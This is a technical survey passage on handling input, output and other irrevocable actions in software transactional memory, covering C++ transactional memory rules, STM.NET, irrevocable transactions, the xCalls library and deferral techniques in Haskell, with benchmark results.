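Spear and colleagues required support for one operation that can reach outside the program, memory allocation. Allocating memory sometimes requires a call to the operating system, and the effects of that call can outlast an aborted attempt. They argue that these effects are harmless because C++ doesn't specify which address a program receives, so no correct program can rely on it. Banning allocation would have greatly restricted what transactions could do, since even adding an item to a list may require more memory.

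The draft wording that followed, C++ committee (WG21) paper P2066R8, has a harsher rule for input and output. If an atomic block performs either, the program's behaviour is "undefined", so the language places no requirements on what the program does. ISO's *Extensions to C++ for Transactional Memory Version 2* (February 2026) keeps this rule. Behaviour is also undefined if the block uses a `volatile` variable or an atomic variable (one that threads can share without a lock), or if an exception leaves the block.

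A compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never happens. If it detects that `launch_missiles` prints, it may infer that `n` is never greater than `k` and remove both the test and the launch. It may also produce a program that launches once, or once per attempt, and it doesn't have to issue a warning.

| Rule | Printing inside the block | Calling a function compiled in another file |
|---|---|---|
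| Atomic block, 2015 | compile-time error | allowed if the function is transaction-safe |
| Synchronized block, 2015 | allowed, but the block must run alone | allowed, but the block may have to run alone |
| 2021 proposal | implementation-defined | implementation-defined |
| Version 2, 2026 | undefined | implementation-defined |

The last row gives programmers less protection than the 2021 proposal did. Even if a compiler's makers document that transactions may call functions in other files, the behaviour is still undefined if one of those functions prints.

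Version 2 is a white paper, and neither it nor the 2015 specification is part of the C++ standard. ISO confirmed the 2015 specification in the same month that version 2 appeared. According to its manual, GCC (2026) still follows the draft that Vyas and colleagues used, so it checks atomic transactions at compile time.

### Microsoft's unrestricted transactions

In the mid-2000s, a Microsoft team set out to add transactions to .NET, the company's platform for running programs in several languages. The team took the opposite approach and chose "unbounded" transactions, which let a programmer put `atomic` around any code, including code that wrote files, called web services or drew windows on the screen. Joe Duffy, who worked on the project in its early years, wrote in a January 2010 retrospective that most code of the time did more than read and write memory.

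The team looked for a way to make each such operation transactional. It decided to hold back console output until the transaction committed. This fails when a transaction prints a question and then waits for the answer, a case Harris had already ruled out. Duffy regards that case as a toy version of a common pattern in networked programs, where one side sends a message and waits for a reply.

Undoing operations had limits too. If a transaction created a Windows event, a signal that threads can wait for, the runtime could undo the creation by closing the event. But another thread could find a named event and use it before the transaction committed.

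Duffy gives another example that involves no input or output. One thread sets a shared flag to 1 and waits for it to change. A second thread waits for the flag to become 1 and then sets it to 2. This works in ordinary code, but if each thread runs its part in a transaction, neither can see the other's change until the other commits, and neither can commit until it sees that change. The same problem affects any code that needs a response from outside its transaction before it can finish. The C++ ban on atomic and `volatile` variables addresses much the same problem.

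Duffy concludes that "very little .NET code would actually run inside an atomic block", apart from collections and pure computation. The released version, STM.NET, let programmers mark which methods could run in a transaction. Microsoft's *STM.NET Contracts aka Access Modifiers for Transactional Memory* explains that a library's author could set a default for the whole library and mark only the methods that differed. A run-time checker and a separate static tool looked for violations.

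The checker was stricter than Clojure's `io!` in one respect. According to Microsoft's *Adopting STM.NET*, it reported a critical violation whenever a transaction called a native method (one compiled outside .NET) not marked as allowing transactions. Duffy nevertheless writes that static checking "only marginally improved matters". It could report problems earlier without making any more existing code fit for transactions.

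Microsoft ended the project in May 2010, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft’s Experiments with Software Transactional Memory Have Ended*. Duffy calls input and output the "elephant in the room", but it was only one of his four disappointments. The others were that code outside transactions could interfere with memory used inside them, that a transaction bound to abort could still alter data another thread had taken for its private use, and that the team never found an application that clearly needed transactions. He wrote this personal account about three years after he left the daily work, and it does not show that input and output alone ended the project.

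### Whether the ban makes transactions too weak

Duffy came to doubt the team's choice of unbounded transactions. He believes limited forms "could be wildly successful at particular tasks" while avoiding many of the problems the team had. A limited system might cap the number of operations in a transaction, or allow only specially marked variables, as Haskell does. He also wonders whether the team should have started with automatic rollback after errors and left concurrency for later, since programmers often make mistakes in code that undoes half-finished changes.

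The new C++ design relies on the same idea. Its success is uncertain, because version 2 describes widespread use as a goal and GCC still follows the older draft.

Others think a ban leaves transactions too weak for real programs. Vyas and colleagues expect that some transactions will always need unsafe operations, such as input or output of shared data. Zardoshti and colleagues complain that programmers cannot even print a line from an atomic transaction while debugging. In *Unifying STM and Side Effects in Clojure*, Jensen, Jensen and Jacobsen (2015) added features to Clojure's transactions for handling side effects.

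The evidence from Memcached only partly supports this view. Of its 24 transactions, 14 failed the first compile-time check, but many of the obstacles were string functions, reference counts and assertions. Better library support could remove most of these without allowing any irrevocable action in a transaction.

To print two balances and their total under the ban, a programmer can copy both balances inside the transaction and print them afterwards. The printed figures will agree with each other, but another thread may change the accounts before the figures appear. In a synchronized block, no other transaction can change the accounts until the printing has finished. Figures that are a moment old are acceptable on a bank statement, but the ban is an obstacle for a program that must act while the values are current, or that needs a reply before it can determine what to commit.

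## Transactions that are not allowed to abort

An irrevocable transaction is one that the runtime guarantees not to abort after a certain point. Until then, the runtime may abort and re-execute it any number of times. Just before its first irrevocable action, the transaction switches mode, and from then on it runs once, through to its commit. If an attempt launches missiles, that same attempt commits, so the runtime never repeats the launch or discards the attempt that made it. C++ synchronized blocks rely on the same guarantee.

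A runtime that promises not to abort a transaction can support programs that a ban on irrevocable actions excludes, including those that need the 33 Linux system calls (out of 284) that Volos and colleagues could neither delay nor undo. Such a transaction can print a question, wait for the answer and then decide what to write. The user still sees the question before the transaction commits, which Harris objected to, but the runtime will not abort the transaction and ask again.

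*Inevitability Mechanisms for Software Transactional Memory* (Spear, Michael and Scott, 2008) calls these transactions "inevitable" and gives the example of a thread that prints a set of numbers while other threads change it. Suppose the set is {1, 3, 5, 7}, and the program commits before each print and starts a new transaction afterwards. After the program prints 1 and 3, another thread could empty the set and add 6 and 8. The program would then print 6 and 8, though the set never contained 1, 3, 6 and 8 together. An irrevocable transaction prints the set as it stood at one moment.

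### Where aborts come from

To guarantee that a transaction will not abort, the runtime has to remove every possible cause. Spear and colleagues distinguish three: the program itself, conflicts over writes, and stale reads.

A program can abort its own transaction, for example by calling `retry`. The runtime can't undo an irrevocable action, so the compiler or the runtime must forbid such calls once a transaction has become irrevocable.

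Conflicts over writes arise because a transaction must take exclusive ownership of a location before changing it. In many STM systems, another transaction that needs the same location may be allowed to abort the owner. The runtime prevents this by resolving every conflict in favor of the irrevocable transaction, which then no longer needs to save the values it overwrites.

Stale reads are harder to prevent. A transaction's log of reads is usually private, so other threads can't tell which values they must not change, and validation at the end would come too late if the transaction has already performed its irrevocable action. The runtime must therefore stop other threads from changing what the transaction has read, and designs differ mainly in how precisely they do this.

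### Locking what the transaction has read

The most precise guard is a lock on each location that the irrevocable transaction reads. Welc, Saha and Adl-Tabatabai proposed this in 2008 under the name "single-owner read locks". Spear, Silverman and colleagues, in *Implementing and Exploiting Inevitability in Software Transactional Memory*, describe an equivalent mechanism that they developed in parallel. It works like this:

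1. The transaction takes a token, of which the program has only one. If another transaction holds it, it waits.
2. It puts a read lock on every location it has read so far and a write lock on every location it has written.
3. It validates its earlier reads. If any is stale, it releases the locks and the token, aborts, and starts again.
4. If all the reads are current, it copies any writes still in its log into memory, where the write locks keep other transactions from using them. It may now perform irrevocable actions.
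5. It locks each further location before using it. If another transaction is in the middle of writing there, the irrevocable transaction aborts it, perhaps after a short wait.
6. At commit, it releases the locks and the token.

The transaction acquires the locks before validating because another thread could otherwise change a value just after the check. Other transactions may still read a read-locked location, but a transaction that tries to write there must wait or abort. The lock needs only one spare bit in the runtime's record for that location, since only one transaction can own the lock at a time.

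In the earlier missile program, suppose `n` starts at 5 and `k` at 8. Thread A reads 5 from `n`, thread B commits new values of 1 for `n` and 3 for `k`, and thread A then reads 3 from `k` and proceeds to the launch. Thread A must become irrevocable before it can launch, so it locks both variables and checks their values. Because `n` no longer holds 5, thread A aborts without launching the missiles.

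Suppose that `n` is 9 and `k` is 4, and that thread B tries to raise `k` to 12 just after thread A has made the switch. `k` is locked, so thread B can't change it until thread A has launched and committed.

### Why there can be only one

Suppose the program had two tokens. Transaction P has read `x` and sent an email, and transaction Q has read `y` and charged a card. P now needs to write `y`, which Q has locked, and Q needs to write `x`, which P has locked. Normally the runtime would break the deadlock by aborting one of them. Here it cannot abort either, so both wait forever.

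Ignoring the locks would not help. P read `x` before Q changed it, so P must come before Q in any order that explains the results. But Q read `y` before P changed it, so Q must also come before P. No order satisfies both requirements, and both irrevocable actions have already happened.

Relaxing the rule requires knowing in advance which data the transactions will access. Spear and colleagues note that program analysis may sometimes show that two irrevocable transactions can never conflict, in which case both could run at once.

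Alternatively, each transaction can declare at the start which objects it will use. It then takes a numbered place in the queue for each object, all in one atomic step, and waits its turn. If transaction P is ahead of transaction Q in the queue for `x`, it is also ahead in the queue for `y`, so Q may have to wait for P but P never waits for Q. *Atomic RMI 2* (2016) describes a system for distributed programs that avoids aborts caused by conflicts by making transactions wait for shared objects. The system recovers some of the lost speed by releasing objects before the transaction ends. However, a transaction often can't declare every object in advance, because what it needs next may depend on what it has just read.

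### How much other work can go on

Spear and colleagues compare six ways to protect the irrevocable transaction's reads. The table leaves out the wait for the token, which all six require. The last two columns concern transactions that don't conflict with the irrevocable one.

| Mechanism | Further wait at the switch? | Can others that only read commit? | Can others that write commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
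| Global read/write lock | yes | no | no |
| Global write lock | no | yes | no |
| Global write lock with a fence | yes | yes | no |
| Writer drain | sometimes | yes | no |
| Read locks | no | yes | yes |
| Read filter | no | yes | yes |

Under the global read/write lock, the irrevocable transaction waits for all running transactions to finish, and other threads stop before starting their next one. The global write lock stops only transactions that write, and can let them run until they commit. Some writers may still be finishing when a transaction becomes irrevocable, so it has to check each location before reading it. The fence removes the need for these checks by making the irrevocable transaction first wait for every active transaction to end. The drain keeps a count of transactions that are committing writes, so the irrevocable transaction waits only for those.

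The read filter replaces individual read locks with a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never misses a member but sometimes includes one that isn't there. The irrevocable transaction adds a location to the filter and then checks whether anyone is writing to it. A writer acquires the location and then checks the filter. If both checked first, each could find no conflict and proceed.

The global read/write lock is the crudest mechanism, but some library calls still require it. An irrevocable transaction may call a library compiled without STM support, and the runtime can't track what that library writes. If nobody can predict those writes, no other mechanism is safe.

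GNU's documentation for GCC's transactional memory library describes a similarly coarse design. A transaction that becomes irrevocable takes a global lock and runs with no other transaction active. The library switches to this mode when a transaction calls a function that has no transactional copy. It also uses serial execution for transactions that repeatedly fail to make progress, so the same lock helps prevent endless re-execution.

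Some early hardware proposals had finer designs. In *Unrestricted Transactional Memory*, Blundell, Lewis and Martin (2006) proposed a processor that aborts an ordinary transaction just before it makes a system call. Software then restarts the transaction in an unrestricted mode, in which it wins every conflict. In the optimised version, other transactions can start and commit while it runs.

Real processors can't complete every transaction in hardware. Chip makers recommend a single global lock as the fallback, according to Titos-Gil, Fernández-Pascual and colleagues in *Concurrent Irrevocability in Best-Effort Hardware Transactional Memory*. Taking the lock aborts every other transaction in progress, and in several simulated benchmarks these aborts accounted for about 80% of the discarded work. The paper's alternative lets other transactions continue until the irrevocable transaction meets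 a conflict, interrupt or similar event that it can't otherwise handle. In simulation, this cut execution time by an average of 12.5%.

### What the queue costs

Even perfect read locks leave a queue for the token. Suppose that all transactions take equally long, that a fraction f of them must be irrevocable from start to finish, and that N threads run them with no conflicts or overhead. Under the global read/write lock, the irrevocable ones run alone and the others share the N threads, so the throughput relative to one thread is

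1 / (f + (1 − f)/N).

With read locks, the others can run at the same time as an irrevocable transaction. Throughput can then rise to N or 1/f, whichever is smaller. For 32 threads, this gives:

| Irrevocable share | Global read/write lock | Read locks, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.4 | 32 |
| 3% | 16.6 | 32 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |

Read locks nearly double throughput when 3% of transactions are irrevocable. They hardly help when half are, because threads spend most of their time waiting for the token. *I/O Operations Within Transactions* objects to the whole approach on the grounds that allowing one irrevocable transaction at a time works in general but "severely limits the scalability and performance" of input and output.

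### Measurements

Spear and colleagues tested their mechanisms with small artificial workloads on an IBM machine with 32 processors, averaging five runs of five seconds for each result. When no transaction was irrevocable, most mechanisms stayed within 10% of the throughput of an STM without them. The drain did worse because every transaction that wrote had to update the drain's shared counter twice.

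In another test, one thread ran all its transactions irrevocably and the others ran ordinary ones. Each transaction accessed 100 locations. The threads read the same data but wrote to separate areas, so ideally none would have slowed the others. Read locks and the larger filters came close to the throughput of the unprotected STM, though the gap widened slightly as the number of threads grew. Under the global write lock, adding threads did not improve throughput. A 64-bit filter also did badly because its false matches forced other transactions to abort.

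Irrevocable transactions can be faster than ordinary ones because some mechanisms let them skip the logging and checking of reads. In one workload, all transactions conflicted and each read hundreds of locations. Running them irrevocably on a single thread was more than 100 times as fast as running them as ordinary transactions, but the advantage had disappeared by 16 threads. A single thread has no conflicts, so the gain must have come from skipping the STM's bookkeeping, and it is not a gain over locks. In another workload, on a linked list, throughput was 50% above the best result for ordinary transactions at every thread count from 1 to 32. Short transactions on a small hash table gained nothing.

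Baugh and Zilles argued that transactions containing input or output tend to run for a long time and conflict with almost everything, so there is little reason to let other transactions run alongside them. Spear and colleagues replied that this may be true of writing to disk but not of lighter operations. Their example was a 3-D game in which some drawing transactions took only 11 microseconds. They ran it on a four-core PC, with one thread drawing the scene and three moving 500 objects.

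With the drain or the global write lock, irrevocable drawing raised the frame rate by 25%, because the drawing thread could pass shared data directly to the graphics library without copying it. The global read/write lock and the fence greatly reduced the frame rate, because drawing one frame could take 510 transactions and each might have to wait. With many of the mechanisms, irrevocable drawing also slowed the objects' movements and made the animation choppy. When the moving threads used irrevocable transactions instead, the drain and the global write lock tripled the rate of movement.

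Results from larger programs are less favourable to a global lock. Volos and colleagues replaced locks with transactions in Berkeley DB, a database library, and used the irrevocable mode of Intel's STM for system calls. In a test that stressed locking and logging, the new version ran at 38% of the original's speed with 15 threads. When the same STM delayed or undid the system calls instead, the program ran at 116% of the original's speed, so most of the loss came from making transactions run alone. The irrevocable version of BIND, a server that looks up internet addresses, ran 39% faster than the original with 14 threads, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an old release whose locks performed badly with many threads.

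### Giving up the right to abort

After the switch, the program can no longer abort its own transaction. Suppose a transaction emails a customer to confirm a withdrawal and then calls `limitedWithdraw`, which finds the balance too low and calls `retry`. The email has already gone out, and rerunning the block would send another.

The remedy is for the transaction to read the balance first, wait if it is too low, and only then make the switch and send the email. Its read lock keeps other threads from spending the money in the meantime. Spear and colleagues also allow a transaction to wait after the switch if it has only read data. They describe another exception, in which part of the transaction waits for a value that the rest hasn't touched, but they expect it to be of limited use because a compiler can't generally check that a program meets the conditions.

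Irrevocable transactions therefore don't restore the composability that a missile launch before `getR` would destroy. After a transaction becomes irrevocable, the program also can't use `orElse` to abandon an alternative or rely on an abort to clean up after an error.

Blundell and colleagues left explicit aborts out of their programming interface. In their design, a transaction can enter the unrestricted mode just by outgrowing the processor's buffers, so a programmer could never be sure that an abort would be possible. They considered this acceptable because they wanted transactions to replace locks, and code that uses locks has no automatic rollback either.

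### When the outside action fails

The runtime can guarantee that it won't abort a transaction for internal reasons, but it can't guarantee that a mail server will accept a message or that a bank will approve a payment. Volos and colleagues stress that programs must still check for failed system calls. They think even an operating system shouldn't guarantee that an operation will succeed, because later versions might introduce new ways for it to fail.

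Suppose a transaction marks an order as paid, switches to irrevocable mode, and charges the customer's card, but the bank declines the charge. The program can respond immediately because the transaction is still running. But the transaction can no longer abort, so the program needs its own code to mark the order as unpaid before committing. If it charged the card before marking the order, it would have nothing to undo.

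If the bank doesn't reply, the program can't tell whether the charge went through. While it waits, it keeps the token and its locks, so no other transaction can become irrevocable. A crash at this point is worse, because the program loses everything in memory, including the order's status, even though the customer may have paid.

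## Delaying an action until commit or undoing it on abort

A runtime can often allow an outside action in a transaction and still be able to abort, by using deferral or compensation. Deferral means recording the action during the transaction and performing it only at or after commit. A program can defer an email this way if nothing else in the transaction depends on it. Compensation means performing the action immediately and, if the attempt aborts, performing a second action meant to cancel the first, such as deleting a file that the transaction created.

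Deferral works only if the rest of the transaction does not depend on the action's reply. Suppose a transaction books a seat on a flight and stores the seat number. A deferred booking happens after the transaction has finished, so the transaction has no seat number to store.

Compensation can handle this case. The transaction books the seat, stores the number and, if it aborts, cancels the booking. But the cancellation has to work, and people outside the transaction have to tolerate the temporary booking. If it took the last seat, the airline may have turned away another customer, and cancelling doesn't undo that. If the airline doesn't allow cancellations, the program can neither delay the booking nor undo it, so it needs an irrevocable transaction.

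Deferral prevents both harms in the missile example. An aborted attempt leaves only a record of the action, which the runtime discards. However, deferral allows a new failure, in which the transaction commits but its action fails, or never starts because the program has crashed.

With compensation, the action still happens on every attempt that reaches it. In the earlier calculation, re-execution with probability p = 0.2 produced 250 surplus actions per 1,000 tasks. If each undo fails with probability q, an average of qp/(1 − p) surplus actions per task remain, or 2.5 per 1,000 tasks when q is 0.01. The others may do harm before the program undoes them.

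### Six classes of system call

The xCalls library combines the two methods. It supplies transactional versions of common system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Volos and colleagues designed it to make each call as early as possible, so that the program learns of errors while it can still respond, but to hold back any call that it could not undo. They sort system calls into six classes:

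| Class | Example | During the transaction | At commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect free | `fstat` (look up a file's details) | make the call | nothing | nothing |
| Reader | `read` from a file | make the call | nothing | move the reading position back |
| Consumer | `recv` from a network connection | make the call and keep the data | nothing | leave the data for later reads |
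| Writer | `write` to a file | save the old contents, then make the call | nothing | write the old contents back |
| Producer | `send` on a network connection | store the message | make the call | discard the message |
| Renegade | `ioctl` (control a device) | make the transaction irrevocable and make the call | nothing | cannot abort |

Readers leave the data in place, as when a program reads a file, but consumers remove it. Once a program reads data from a network connection, the operating system no longer holds it, and the library can't push it back. The library therefore keeps the data in a shared buffer, where the next attempt or another thread will find it. Harris had proposed the same remedy for consumed input.

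Some operations need both methods. When a transaction creates a file whose name is already in use, the library renames the old file and then creates the new one. If the transaction aborts, the library removes the new file and restores the old name. If the transaction commits, the library deletes the old file. Deletion comes last because it is the only step the library can't easily reverse.

Volos and colleagues also classified all 284 Linux system calls. They found 88 that only read and so need no special treatment, 66 that a library could defer, 97 that it could compensate for, and 33 that need an irrevocable transaction. (Their prose gives the first figure as 84, but only the 88 in their table brings the total to 284.) A library could therefore defer or compensate for 163 calls, or 57% of the total, though xCalls itself has only 27 functions, for files, communication and threads. None of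 the three programs that the researchers converted made any of the 33 difficult calls inside a transaction.

Because the library holds messages until commit, a transaction can't send a request and wait for the answer. It also can't interact with a thread it starts, because the library doesn't create the thread until commit.

### Locks on files and connections

The library uses locks called sentinels to keep other threads away from tentative changes to objects that the operating system manages, such as open files and network connections. A transaction takes an object's sentinel before using the object and holds the sentinel until it commits or aborts.

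Two transactions can deadlock if each holds a sentinel that the other needs. Neither is irrevocable, so the library can abort one, undo its calls and release its sentinels. Before restarting that transaction, the library takes all the sentinels the transaction has needed so far, in an order that is the same for every transaction.

Sentinels don't fully protect a file. The sentinels for reading and writing belong to a file descriptor, the number a program receives when it opens a file. A program that opens the same file twice has two descriptors, so two transactions can use the file at once. Sentinels also don't stop other programs from using the file, so whether compensation is acceptable depends on which other programs use it.

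### When a deferred action or an undo fails

Suppose a transaction marks an order as shipped and defers two messages, one to the warehouse and one to the customer. It commits, the first message goes out, and the connection fails before the second. The runtime can't abort a transaction that has committed, and it couldn't recall the first message anyway.

Volos and colleagues leave the repair to the program. Each xCall takes an extra variable, which the library sets if the call fails at commit or its undo fails. After the transaction, the program checks these variables and can resend the second message or correct the order in a new transaction. The program can also pass one variable to several calls and test it once, but then the variable shows only that at least one of them failed.

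The program may therefore receive an error much later than it would with locks. Code that handled a failed `send` immediately after the call has to move to the end of the transaction. Volos and colleagues criticise earlier systems for hiding such failures from the program. They suggest that an operating system could reserve resources in advance to make late failures rarer.

If an undo fails, re-executing the transaction can duplicate the effect that wasn't undone. Suppose an attempt adds a line to a log file and aborts, but the library can't remove the line. If the runtime runs the transaction again, the file will contain the line twice. To prevent this, a program can tell the library not to re-execute the transaction after a failed undo. The file will still contain one line from an attempt that never committed, and the program must handle it.

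The right response to a failed undo depends on the program. The converted version of BIND, the address server, ignores a failure to undo a log write, because the original also ignored errors when writing the log. XMMS, a music player, tries the undo again in case the cause was temporary, such as a shortage of memory. If that fails too, it stops playing the song. Neither response would be adequate if a program failed to undo a payment.

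The order of the undos also matters. If a transaction changes a file's contents from A to B and then from B to C, undoing the second change restores B, and then undoing the first restores A. In the opposite order, the file would end up holding B. *Architectural Semantics for Practical Transactional Memory*, a proposal by McDonald, Chung and colleagues for processors with transactional memory, therefore specifies that undo functions should run in the reverse of the order the program registered them, and deferred actions in the original order.

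### Results on three programs

Volos and colleagues compared xCalls with the programs' original locks and with the irrevocable mode of Intel's STM. The last two columns give performance as a percentage of the version with locks:

| Program and test | Threads | xCalls | Irrevocable mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DB, locking and logging | 15 | 116% | 38% |
| Berkeley DB, TPC-C (a standard database test) | 15 | 54% | 30% |
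| BIND, address queries | 14 | 170% | 139% |
| XMMS, playing a song | 2 | 96% | 99% |

The gains over locks were 16% and 70%, both in tests where threads competed heavily for the original locks. In the TPC-C test, Berkeley DB lost almost half its speed. Volos and colleagues traced the loss to the STM. For each database transaction, the version with STM spent an average of 33 milliseconds in the STM's code, while the version with locks spent 23 milliseconds in all its code outside the operating system. XMMS used only two threads and did little work, so neither method noticeably affected it.

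xCalls was faster than the irrevocable mode in all three server tests, where several transactions could make system calls at once. With a single thread there was nothing to gain, and in small tests of file operations xCalls was slower because of its buffers and sentinels. Overwriting part of a file cost the most, since the library had to read the old contents first. Adding to the end cost the least, since the undo only has to shorten the file.

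Opening files was slower than in the irrevocable mode, even with 16 threads. The library took a single global lock each time it opened a file, in case another transaction was creating or deleting the same file. Removing that lock as an experiment raised the speed nearly to that of ordinary system calls.

### Returning an action in Haskell

Haskell programmers can defer an action without any special library, because a transaction can return an action as its result. Simon Peyton Jones, one of the designers of Haskell's STM, gave a version of the missile program that does this in *SimonPJ and Tim Harris explain STM*. With the variables used earlier, it is:

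```haskell
action <- atomically (do
  count <- readTVar n
  limit <- readTVar k
  if count > limit
    then return launchMissiles
    else return (return ()))
action
```

The transaction chooses between a launch and `return ()`, an action that does nothing. The last line performs the chosen action. If validation fails, the runtime discards the choice along with the log, and the next attempt chooses again.

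This method is awkward when several functions need to defer actions, because each must return its action to its caller. Simon Marlow, another of the designers, suggested a helper function called `afterCommit` that would just return the action it was given. Van Laarhoven (2010), in *Proposed addition to stm*, objected that the name was misleading. A programmer might write `afterCommit (print 1)` and later `afterCommit (print 2)` in one transaction and expect the program to print both numbers. It would print only 2, because a transaction returns only its last result.

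A short gap also separates the commit from the action. One Haskell thread can interrupt another at almost any point by throwing an exception into it. If the exception arrives in the gap, memory may record a launch that never happened. The mailing-list message *joinAtomicallyWithMask, and a potential resource leak in http-client* discusses functions that prevent this by delaying such exceptions. These functions don't help if the whole program crashes.

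Peyton Jones considered adding a function, `onCommit`, that would let code anywhere in a transaction add an action to a list for the runtime to perform after commit. He called it "pure programming convenience", because returning the action from the transaction could achieve the same thing. He did not guarantee that the memory changes and the action would appear as one step.

He thought a second function, `retryWith`, would add a new capability. It would undo the transaction, perform an action and run the transaction again. A transaction that found too little text in an input buffer could use it to request more. Here the programmer wants a failed attempt to have an effect, so the action must be safe to repeat.

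### A queue and a worker thread

A transaction can also put the action in a queue in shared memory, for a separate worker thread to perform. Benjamin Franksen suggested this in the same discussion as a way to print from a transaction. Using the earlier `withdraw` function, it looks like this:

```haskell
withdrawAndTell :: TQueue (IO ()) -> TVar Int -> Int -> STM ()
withdrawAndTell queue acc amount = do
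  withdraw acc amount
  writeTQueue queue (putStrLn "Money withdrawn")

worker :: TQueue (IO ()) -> IO ()
worker queue = forever (do
  action <- atomically (readTQueue queue)
  action)
```

A `TQueue` is a queue made of transactional variables, so adding to it is an ordinary memory write. The new entry appears in the queue at the same instant as the new balance if the withdrawal commits, and disappears if it aborts. Any function can add to the queue without involving its caller. The worker performs the actions in the order their transactions committed.

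The last line of `worker` is easy to forget. In the mailing-list discussion *stm onCommit*, Silvio Frischknecht posted a similar design whose worker took each action from the queue but never performed it. The program would compile and silently do nothing, because taking an action from a queue only returns it as a value.

Gundry (2015), in *stm onCommit*, warned of two other problems. If an action throws an exception, it stops the worker, and the program silently loses every later action. A slow action makes all the others wait behind it. The programmer can catch exceptions in the worker or use several workers, but several workers may perform the actions out of order.

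The worker above removes an action from the queue before performing it, so a crash between the two steps loses the action. If the worker performed the action first, a crash between the steps could duplicate its effect, provided that the queue survived. This queue is in memory and would not survive a crash, which is why databases keep such queues in permanent storage.

### Acting just before the commit

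A deferred action can also run after validation but before the commit. By then the runtime can guarantee that no conflict will abort the transaction, but it hasn't yet published the memory changes, so it can still discard them if the action fails. Schröder (2015), in *Durability and Contention in Software Transactional Memory*, added a function to GHC that works this way:

```haskell
atomicallyWithIO :: STM a -> (a -> IO b) -> IO b
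```

The second argument, which Schröder calls a finalizer, receives the transaction's result and returns an action. The runtime performs the action only once the transaction is certain to pass validation, and the transaction commits only if the action finishes without an exception. In one of Schröder's examples, a box office takes the next ticket number and prints the ticket. If the printer is out of paper, the printing action throws an exception and the number remains available. If the transaction had instead returned the printing action or queued it for later, it would already have used up the number by the time printing failed.

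Schröder mainly wanted to save a program's data to disk. If a program commits first and saves afterwards, a second transaction can commit and save before the first has finished saving, so the disk may record the two in the wrong order. A finalizer prevents this by "freezing" the transaction's variables while the finalizer runs. Other transactions can read these variables but must wait to commit changes to them.

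A finalizer can also take user input. Schröder's cash machine shows the customer the balance after a withdrawal, asks for confirmation, and cancels the withdrawal if the customer declines. The answer can determine whether the transaction commits, but it can't change what the transaction writes, because the transaction's code has already finished. For the same reason, a seat number from an airline would still arrive too late to be stored in the same transaction.

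The method is safest when the finalizer performs a single action that either succeeds completely or does nothing. David Turner (2015), replying to Schröder's announcement on a mailing list, described a finalizer that writes several records to disk and runs out of space partway through. The runtime restores the old memory, but the records already written stay on the disk. The cash machine would have the same problem if it jammed after paying out half the money. In the thread *STM Finalizers*, Schröder confirmed that programmers must clean up such effects themselves.

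Turner also noticed that an exception from another thread might arrive just after the finalizer had finished, and the runtime would then discard the transaction even though its action had succeeded. Schröder then changed the implementation to delay such exceptions.

Schröder allowed only one finalizer per transaction because of a problem with an existing library, stm-io-hooks, which let any function in a transaction register its own action. In Schröder's example, one function sets a variable to 1 and registers an action that saves the 1 to disk, while another registers an action that fails. Each is sensible alone, but if a transaction calls both, the second action's failure resets the variable after the first has saved the new value. xCalls has the opposite problem. If the second of two deferred actions fails, the memory changes remain but that action is missing. Changing when the actions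 run therefore changes the kind of inconsistency but doesn't prevent it.

Schröder later asked GHC's developers to adopt the function, in a feature request also titled *STM Finalizers*. Peyton Jones objected that a finalizer could hold up other transactions for any length of time, and that it would deadlock if it ran a transaction that changed one of the frozen variables. Schröder replied that such a deadlock was unlikely to happen by accident and that the runtime would detect it. Another developer suspected that there were less obvious deadlocks, such as two finalizers each trying to change a variable that the other's transaction had frozen.

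Peyton Jones and Marlow preferred a queue with a worker thread. Marlow pointed out that a thread can wait for its action by watching a transactional variable that the worker sets when finished. He also noted that a queue allows more concurrency because it freezes nothing. A queue would also save the data in the order the transactions committed. But it would not return a ticket number when the printer fails, because the transaction has committed by then. The copy of the request on GHC's current tracker lists its resolution as "Unresolved".

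### Hiding the gap between commit and action

With a returned action or a queue, other threads can see the memory changes before the action has happened. Zhou, Luchangco and Spear (2017), in *Extending Transactional Memory with Atomic Deferral*, hide this gap by locking the data that the action uses. The programmer passes the runtime a function to defer and a list of the shared objects it will use. In C++-like code, a transaction that prints two account balances and their total would be:

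```cpp
atomic {
  int x = a.balance(), y = b.balance();
  atomic_defer([=] { printf("%d + %d = %d\n", x, y, x + y); }, a, b);
}
```

Each account has a built-in lock. The runtime carries out the deferral as follows:

1. When the transaction calls `atomic_defer`, it takes the locks of `a` and `b` and adds the printing function to a private list. Taking a lock is a transactional write, so an abort undoes it.
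2. The transaction commits. Its memory changes and its hold on the locks become visible together.
3. Under STM, the runtime waits for any transactions that were already running to finish or abort.
4. The thread runs the deferred functions in order and releases each function's locks when it finishes.

Every method of an account first checks the lock. If another thread holds it, the calling transaction has to wait, so no transaction can see the accounts between the commit and the printing. Unlike with a plain ban on output, the figures are still current when they appear, and transactions that use other accounts can carry on.

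Atomic deferral doesn't need the single token that irrevocable transactions share. Two irrevocable transactions can deadlock because each may need new data after it has lost the ability to abort. A transaction that defers its actions has finished its own reads and writes by the time it commits, and it already holds the locks for everything its deferred functions will use. The programmer must list every shared object that those functions touch. If the list is incomplete, threads can interfere with each other's data.

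The programmer must also decide when the function reads its data. The code above copies the balances into `x` and `y` immediately. If the function read the accounts itself, its output would reflect any changes the transaction made after calling `atomic_defer`.

Locks also let a program control the order of writes to disk. Suppose it must not write a second file until the first is safely stored. The deferred function for the first file writes the data, waits for the disk to confirm, and sets a flag in a locked object. Before writing the second file, a transaction checks the flag. If the first file's transaction has committed but its write is still in progress, the second transaction waits at the lock.

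If output fails temporarily, the deferred function can try again while it still holds the locks, and other transactions will see only the final result. If the failure is permanent, the function must repair the memory changes itself, because they have already taken effect. The locks also have no effect on anyone outside the program, such as a person reading the printout. Zhou and colleagues write that "irrevocability is the only known solution" when a later step in the transaction needs the action's result.

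Zhou and colleagues measured the method on dedup, a benchmark program that compresses data. Its output step had forced transactions to run one at a time. Deferring the output fixed this, but the program still ran poorly with many threads because it also compressed data inside transactions. Once they deferred the compression too, the program ran about ten times as fast as the original transactional version on a 36-core machine, matching the version with locks. Much of the gain came from deferring the compression, a long computation that was not irrevocable.

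Smaller tests show when the locks are worth their overhead. When all threads wrote to one file, atomic deferral was slower than irrevocable transactions, because the threads had to take turns anyway and the runtime still did the extra work needed to support aborts. With four files, it performed about as well as a separate lock for each file.

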